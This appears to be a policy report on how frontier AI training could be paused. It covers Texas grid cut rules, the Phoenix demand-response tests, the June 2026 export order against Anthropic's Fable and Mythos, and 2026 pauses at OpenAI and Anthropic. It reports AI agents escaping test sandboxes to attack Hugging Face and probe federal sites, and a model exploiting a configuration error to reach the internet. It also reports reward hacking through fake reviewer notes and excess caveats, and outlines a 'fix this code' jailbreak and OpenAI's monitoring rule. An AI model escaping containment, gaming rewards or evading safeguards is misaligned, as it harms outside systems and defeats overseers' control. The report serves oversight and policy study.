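The PUC published draft connection standards in March 2026. According to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), they covered new sites of 75 megawatts or more, sites that grew to that size, and larger sites that added at least 75 megawatts. Under that wording, a 100-megawatt data centre could have added 50 megawatts without coming under the standards.

The commission adopted a softer version on 18 September. It dropped the draft's non-refundable connection fee of $50,000 per megawatt and extended the deadlines for new sites to start drawing power (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Neither change affects ERCOT's authority to order cuts, which comes from the Act.

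The Act lets the PUC attach conditions when a large customer sets up beside an existing power plant, and in July 2026 the commission did so for a 260-megawatt AI data centre next to a wind farm. The order provides for 60 minutes' notice of a power cut when practicable, according to Wilden (2026) in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*. Wilden suggests the order could become a template for similar sites. An hour is normally enough to save a checkpoint.

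A June 2026 ERCOT framework also gives large customers a way to connect to the grid if they agree to let ERCOT cut their power when local transmission lines are overloaded, according to the American Public Power Association.

The legal position is not completely settled. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) lists actions "taken and underway", including a requirement for new data centres to reduce power quickly on ERCOT's instruction, but does not specify whether that action has been taken or is still underway. In the same release, the PUC and ERCOT ask the legislature to clarify their authority to set further reliability requirements, so they evidently expect someone to challenge that authority.

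The state has more power over sites that are still waiting to connect. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that in August Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection queue and warned that developers who failed to disclose their owners and finances could be denied grid access. Abbott also paused new connections during the audit. The queue stood at 474 gigawatts.

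### Slowing and pausing jobs in Phoenix

A data centre can often meet a request for less power without shutting down. In May 2025 the company Emerald AI tested software that lowers a cluster's power use by slowing or pausing selected jobs. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. For three hours during peak local electricity demand, the cluster had to use 25% less power than its average.

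The team sorted jobs into four tiers by how much delay their users would tolerate. Flex 0 jobs could not slow down. Flex 1 jobs could lose up to 10% of their average throughput over three to six hours, Flex 2 jobs up to 25% and Flex 3 jobs up to half. The team tried four mixes of jobs and put pretraining in Flex 3 every time. It put fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) in Flex 2 or 3. Most inference was Flex 0, although one mix included inference that could wait.

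The software could save power by limiting the power of each GPU, pausing a job, or giving a job fewer GPUs. Training jobs saved a checkpoint before a pause or a change in their number of GPUs. On 1 May, during peak demand at the utility Arizona Public Service, the software paused some jobs and took GPUs away from others. Two days later, during peak demand at a second utility, Salt River Project, it combined pauses with power limits. It left the Flex 0 jobs alone both times.

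The cluster met the target on both days. Its power use fell gradually over 15 minutes, stayed 25% lower for three hours, and rose again without exceeding its earlier level. The team ran 33 experiments in all, with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within the limit for its tier.

This last result is weaker than it sounds, because a pretraining job could lose half its throughput and still count as a success. The team also chose the jobs and tiers, with advice from industry partners, and measured in advance how each job responded to less power. Most of the authors work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, and the others work for NVIDIA, Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

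The power figures come from NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which measures consumption at the GPUs. The 25% saving therefore leaves out cooling and the rest of the building, so the percentage saved at the utility's meter was probably smaller.

The test was also far below Senate Bill 6's 75-megawatt threshold. The paper gives 400 watts as the typical maximum for this GPU, and at that level the whole cluster's GPUs would draw about 102 kilowatts, roughly 1/730 of the threshold. Several jobs also shared the cluster, so the software could pause some while others continued. A frontier pretraining run may fill an entire site with one job whose chips work in lockstep. Its operator could not pause a quarter of the job and would have to stop the whole run or slow every chip. In Phoenix, moderate power limits slowed pretraining more than fine-tuning or inference.

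A London trial reported in March 2026 was faster but no larger. It used the same software on 96 newer NVIDIA GPUs, according to T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026). Over more than 200 simulated grid events, the cluster cut its demand by up to 40%, and in one case by about 30% within 30 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia-backed trial shows AI data centers can flexibly adjust power use*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one data centre could run at 10% of capacity for ten hours. That is hard to reconcile with a maximum cut of 40%, and may be a misreporting of a 10% cut that lasted ten hours.

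*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites bigger projects on the way: a pilot with the utility Silicon Valley Power, a project in Manassas, Virginia, and one gigawatt of data-centre demand response (agreements to use less power on request) that Google announced it had signed up. A gigawatt is almost 10,000 times the maximum draw of the Phoenix GPUs, but Google's figure counts signed agreements, which are weaker evidence than a measured cut.

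### From a power cut to a training pause

ERCOT can check that a site has cut its power use by reading the meter, but that isn't enough for a requester who wants one particular run to stop. In one of the Phoenix mixes, the largest pretraining job occupied eight of the cluster's 32 machines. Pausing that job would have cut GPU power by close to a quarter. The software could have saved the same amount by slowing other jobs and letting that one continue, and the meter reading would have been the same. Colangelo and colleagues knew what had happened to each job because their software ran inside the cluster and recorded throughput. A meter is more useful for checking that a whole site is idle.

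Software like Emerald AI's might therefore help a requester more than the meter would. When it receives an outside signal, it saves a checkpoint and pauses the job without anyone at the developer having to type a command. But if the developer assigns the tiers, it could put its frontier run in Flex 0 and offer only minor experiments for pausing.

Backup power is a bigger gap, because a site with enough generators can fully obey an ERCOT backup order and keep every job running. This outcome is good for the grid, and the industry promotes it. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists stored electricity and a data centre's own generation among the ways to draw less from the grid, alongside moving the computing elsewhere. Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT no power to switch the generators off, though emissions limits still apply and may restrict how long customers can run them.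 An order meant to stop training would have to forbid the computing itself, whatever the source of the electricity.

The cuts are also much shorter than a training pause would be. Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the US could add up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres if they used about 25% less power for up to 200 hours a year, which is equivalent to switching off completely for 50 hours. A six-week pause lasts 1,008 hours, about 20 times as long, and not even Flex 3 allows a job to stop for weeks. When a power cut ends, everyone wants the jobs to resume and the scheduler can restart them automatically, whereas the requester of a safety pause needs to prevent an automatic restart.

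The difference in cost is larger still. For 100,000 accelerators, a 25% power cut lasting three hours is equivalent to 75,000 idle accelerator-hours, or $150,000 at the illustrative price of $2 an hour. Idling all of them for six weeks would cost $202 million. Developers' willingness to put up with short power cuts is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a six-week pause.

The speed of an emergency cut is not worth copying either, because large computing sites that suddenly drop off the grid can cause the disturbances that operators are trying to avoid. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* that in July 2026 the PUC approved rules meant to keep large computing loads connected during brief swings in voltage or frequency. If several developers had to stop at once, a gradual reduction over 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, would be safer for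 the grid and would make almost no difference to a pause of several weeks.

The timing is probably the most useful part of the Texas approach to copy. The state settles who can order a cut, and has the equipment installed, before a site opens, when the developer badly wants a connection and so has a reason to agree. An evaluator who asks for a pause halfway through a run has nothing comparable to offer. A government could require a tested way of stopping training as a condition of connecting a large data centre. Senate Bill 6 would not be enough for this because it deals only with electricity.

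## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Both models had already finished training and were in service.

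### From launch to shutdown

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it, then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told the government.

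The most reliable dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The main source for the hours before the order is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed people.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
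| 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, via Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success | Unnamed official, via Axios |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source, via Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
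| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable returns for customers worldwide | Anthropic |

The 90-minute deadline is the least certain entry. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports it, but from a "source familiar with Anthropic" who may be the same person. The source said nobody had previously warned the company of a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks that morning. According to Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, the administration had asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours. These could all be partial accounts of the same day, with a request in the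 morning and an ultimatum in the early afternoon. If there was a deadline, it passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running, and the letter arrived almost three hours later.

The accounts also differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company gave notice several times and the government did not object. Demir (2026), citing Axios, reports a source's much stronger claim that the government had approved the launch.

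Once Anthropic had a legal order, it needed about four and a half hours to comply.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

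The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A payment card or internet address may suggest where a customer is, but it doesn't reveal their citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, and National Law Review points out that an American firm could break the rules if its own systems passed on a foreign employee's requests. Faced with criminal penalties, Anthropic shut off both models for all users.

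Officials seem to have wanted the models offline. According to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources recalled his words as "That's the point." The nationality rule was therefore probably a way to get the models withdrawn altogether. Commerce could require a licence for exports, but it would have had more difficulty finding a law that let it order a company to withdraw an AI model.

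The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not stop American employees from using the models inside the company, so internal inference could legally continue.

### The legal route

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such letters take effect without the public consultation normally required for a new regulation. According to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. They usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies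 had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The order is lawful only if the model counts as "technology" under the export rules. Those rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Commerce must also show that answering a user's prompt "releases" the model to them, and this is the weakest step. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009,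 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

The government could reply that access to a model may be almost as good as possession, because users can copy some of its abilities through distillation. But according to Harvard Law Review, people can also reverse-engineer the finished version of an ordinary program, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes such programs. The government could also argue that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

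Lutnick also relied on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That rule lists certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds.

On 23 June, while Anthropic was negotiating, Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

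### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The government's concern began with Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic says exceeds that of any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who got past them could in principle use the same abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not match Mythos, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic. At least five other companies had also called officials before the shutdown.

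The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing dangerous. It tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they found the same flaws Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and it argued that withdrawing models over them would halt all new releases in the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set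 out in law.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work.

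The published evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak achieved, although most of it comes from the company or from an expert it chose. The evidence is less conclusive about what the jailbreak could have achieved against harder targets. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, suggests testing this on real, unpatched code in which Mythos found an exploit that weaker models could not, to see whether people using the jailbreak on Fable do better than people using the weaker models. Anthropic's account covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. An unnamed official said the government ran its own tests, but Axios gives no results.

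Some reporting suggested another motive, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the claim came from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

Though thezvi thinks the case against Fable was absurd, he thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards. This is sensible advice for a developer facing an urgent request, at least if the interruption is short and easy to reverse. Anthropic would have lost some sales but might have avoided an order with no end date.

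### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. An unnamed official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rejected the early fixes. The final version blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, by Anthropic's figures, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

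In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable in place. A third letter ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

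When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. It also promised to work on a common security standard for the industry. Nobody has said publicly that these promises were conditions of the release, but Lutnick mentioned a commitment to cooperate on standards and releases in his letter of 26 June, so that commitment probably helped.

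Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no expiry date. It also did not describe the threat, so Anthropic had no technical standard to meet and had to find out in meetings what would satisfy several agencies. A suspension agreement could avoid much of this by specifying in advance the tests for resuming and who judges them.

### Other holds in 2026

Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* confirms that the company began with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI said this should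 not become the normal way to release models. On 3 July Axios still described GPT-5.6 as on hold.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release, lasting up to 30 days, but the details were unfinished. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. After the Anthropic order, one person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its own security concerns. Still, a request from a government that has recently issued an order carries more weight than the same request from an evaluator.

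In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers for a time. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Testers at AISI had helped examine Fable before its launch. The hold matters for pauses because an evaluator without access to a model cannot discover a reason to stop its successor.

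### Could the same power stop a training run?

None of these holds touched training, so how such an order would apply to it can only be inferred from how the June order worked. The legal argument would be stronger in one respect, because employees who work directly with a model's weights have access to the technology itself. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both think the export rules fit this case better than a customer's use of a chatbot. Mayer Brown thinks the order, read broadly, could also require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. BIS could perhaps send a letter barring every foreign national from working on an unfinished model.

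But such a letter probably wouldn't stop the run. The June order stopped everyone's access because customers' nationality was unknown. US employers, however, have to check that their staff may legally work, so a developer could quickly identify its foreign employees and continue the run with the others. A small American team might keep a pretraining run going for weeks, with the scheduler restarting failed jobs. The letter would still slow the work, perhaps badly if the company relied on foreign nationals to fix difficult faults. It would have more effect on a run that used data centres abroad, since copying the weights there would be an export in the ordinary sense.

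Commerce would also have less evidence about a half-trained model, because nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. In June it could point to the known abilities of Mythos. Testing the latest checkpoint would help, but the model might look harmless until late in the run. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain easily. He would have less need to ask for this if export law already clearly covered training.

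The government might do better to use the licence requirement as a threat. If it warned a developer that it would restrict the finished model as it restricted Fable, the developer would have to decide whether to keep spending money on a model it might not be able to sell. The threat would work poorly against a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research, because American staff could still use it.

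An order to pause training would also be much harder for outsiders to observe. Anyone with an account could see on the evening of 12 June that Fable was unavailable, but customers would not notice if a training run stopped or quietly restarted. "Is informed" letters are also confidential, and the public learned of this one quickly because Axios reported it and Anthropic announced it. If Commerce and a developer both kept quiet about an order to pause training, rivals would not know there was a pause to join.

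An order that cut off no customers might leave only the developer to challenge it. Legion LegalTech could sue because it had lost a product it used. A developer has the strongest case, but it needs the government's goodwill for its next release, and thezvi thinks suing would have mostly ended Anthropic's hopes of a settlement.

Anthropic lost sales when it took Fable offline, but its other models stayed available and could presumably use some of the same chips. By contrast, a developer that stopped training would still owe rent on its booked chips. At the illustrative rate of $2 an hour each, 100,000 accelerators left idle for 18 days would cost $86.4 million.

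Pausing a training run as quickly as the June shutdown would pose no problem, since even 90 minutes leaves time to save a checkpoint. Repairing the model during the pause could be harder, because the people who understand the fault may be among those the order excludes. Rozenshtein raised this danger in June, and Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for their exemption on Mythos. An order meant to make a run safer should, from the start, exempt the staff needed for testing and repairs.

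## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commerce Department's June order took two finished models out of service, but Anthropic could keep training new ones. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training by choice. There is no public sign that an outsider ordered or requested any of these pauses, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an unwelcome request. They still provide the fullest public account of what a frontier developer has to do to stop training and start it again.

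The summer pauses at both companies followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake in an outside company's test environment.

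| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, if the run could execute code or reach the internet | Other inference | Varied by workload |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Other research and work on products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Start date not published |
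| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal inference of the most capable models | Not published | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller-scale work | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

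OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted inference. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which involves running a model without training it, so a pause limited to training would not have covered the kind of work that caused the incident.

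OpenAI restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly. Its engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Jobs that ran untrusted code needed stronger isolation, and the company added barriers so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. It applied the strictest requirements to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and to all work on cyber skills. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move.

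An operator can release a held queue in seconds, so the delay came from checking and rebuilding the environments. A requester who wants a developer to fix something during a pause should expect the paused work to resume in stages, and may want to help decide the order.

OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued, and describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

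OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, as Forlini also reports. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* lists this finding as one of two reasons for the pause. But OpenAI described the two-week pause as finished on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, three days before the finding. Early test results may have influenced the decision, but the framework's rule probably did not trigger it.

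OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check that the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI's statements leave unclear whether the large run had begun before the pause. In August the company called it "planned", but in September it said it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". If the run had not begun, OpenAI only had to leave a job in the queue, which is much easier than halting one that fills a cluster.

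OpenAI made these decisions itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Companies can also easily change commitments of this kind. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework when it announced the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026.

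Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or somebody makes them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees developers will take that time.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure for stopping suspicious activity may be more useful to other developers than the pauses themselves. Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to larger AI systems, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging something.

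If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if the alert and the decision each take the full half hour, the activity should stop within an hour of detection, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted several days.

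OpenAI's rule treats uncertainty as a reason to pause, which makes stopping the default. Normally somebody has to argue for interrupting an expensive run, and a tired engineer at 3 a.m. may prefer to wait for more evidence.

Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI wrote that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". If OpenAI's description is accurate, a person still has to enter the command and could hesitate. That person also has to put the job on hold properly, or the recovery software might restart it within minutes.

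The monitoring covers RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered all inference in which Astra uses tools. It does not cover pretraining, presumably because a model takes no actions while it learns from stored data. The rule is designed to catch a model misbehaving and would not stop a run merely because the model was becoming too capable.

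An outside evaluator could use the same procedure if a suspension agreement gave it the right to issue a highest-priority alert. The developer would have to stop unless it could show within half an hour that the alert was false. OpenAI has not described any such right. A developer would probably want a limit on the number of alerts, though an hour-long false alarm would be a small disruption compared with a pause of weeks.

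OpenAI estimates that the monitoring itself adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The increase in total training compute is smaller, because updating the model's weights is not inference. If an RL run uses 100,000 accelerators and 60,000 of them generate the model's answers, monitoring would take the equivalent of another 12,000. Over 90 days that comes to about 26 million accelerator-hours, as much as leaving all 100,000 idle for nearly 11 days.

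### Eleven days in September

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped RL training of its most capable models and stopped running them internally, a broader stop than the two-week RL pause in the summer. None of the reports mentions an interruption for customers.

The reports disagree on the dates. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But OpenAI wrote in its 23 October post, quoted in The Tribune, that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, and NDTV's date may be a typo for the 20th. If the incident did happen on 2 September, OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing, which would be strange because it gives its staff 30 minutes to do so.

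The pause became public only around 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Either OpenAI paused training about five days before announcing it, or it stopped some work on 20 September and the rest later.

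OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but named no test or outside judge. After finishing the work, it reported that it had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of the research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting configuration mistakes and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a common data compression tool. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its networks, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training.

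These tests required inference too, so OpenAI must have either used less capable models for them or made an exception to its own pause. It is unclear from the reports which it did. An outside party requesting a pause would need to settle this beforehand, because a strict ban on internal inference could prevent the tests that show when it is safe to restart.

The pause may not have covered pretraining. OpenAI listed RL training and internal inference as the work that resumed, and pretraining poses little risk of a model reaching the internet. If a pretraining run was under way in September, it may have continued throughout. In that case the pause would still have addressed the incident, but a requester who wanted to delay the next model would have got much less delay than the headlines suggested.

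### Changes to Anthropic's RL training

Anthropic had trouble with its RL training well before the summer incidents. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company returned to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks before continuing.

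When checkpoints are half an hour apart, an abrupt stop loses 15 minutes of training on average. The three-day loss, 288 times larger, was necessary because the latest checkpoint already contained the bad behaviour. A developer that pauses for safety reasons may face the same problem, so it should keep checkpoints from well before the stop. If it deletes old ones to save storage, it may have to choose between a damaged model and a much longer rollback.

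In April Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments, the sets of tasks, software and scoring rules that a model practises on, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after repairs. Training could presumably continue on the others.

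That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria would suit a suspension agreement better than OpenAI's promise to resume when confident, as long as someone outside the company could read them.

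After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its unreleased models' higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It also paused outside cyber evaluations of these models and, briefly, its own. It built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version used in training so that the model would not learn to evade it.

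By 31 August most RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were waiting for a person to review them, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

Pausing an environment is a much smaller step than pausing a run. If a run draws its tasks from many environments, engineers can remove the dangerous ones and keep every chip busy with the rest. Anthropic did not say how much of its RL training came from the environments it paused. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than the evaluation pause, but notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped everything. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time, and the post guesses that the model had finished training some time before.

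Anthropic also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. OpenAI's staff could make the same mistake under the company's 30-minute rule, which depends on a similar judgement made under more time pressure. A requirement for conclusive evidence helps only if staff apply it strictly.

### Anthropic delays its next pretraining run

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the extra time was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions).

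Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

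Smaller-scale work continued. Profil's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* relays a footnote to the announcement in which Amodei said this work would let Anthropic recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. If the small experiments also make the January run more efficient, the delay to the finished model could be shorter than six weeks.

Amodei argued that even six weeks is substantial, because the top US companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than a year. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei called these "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

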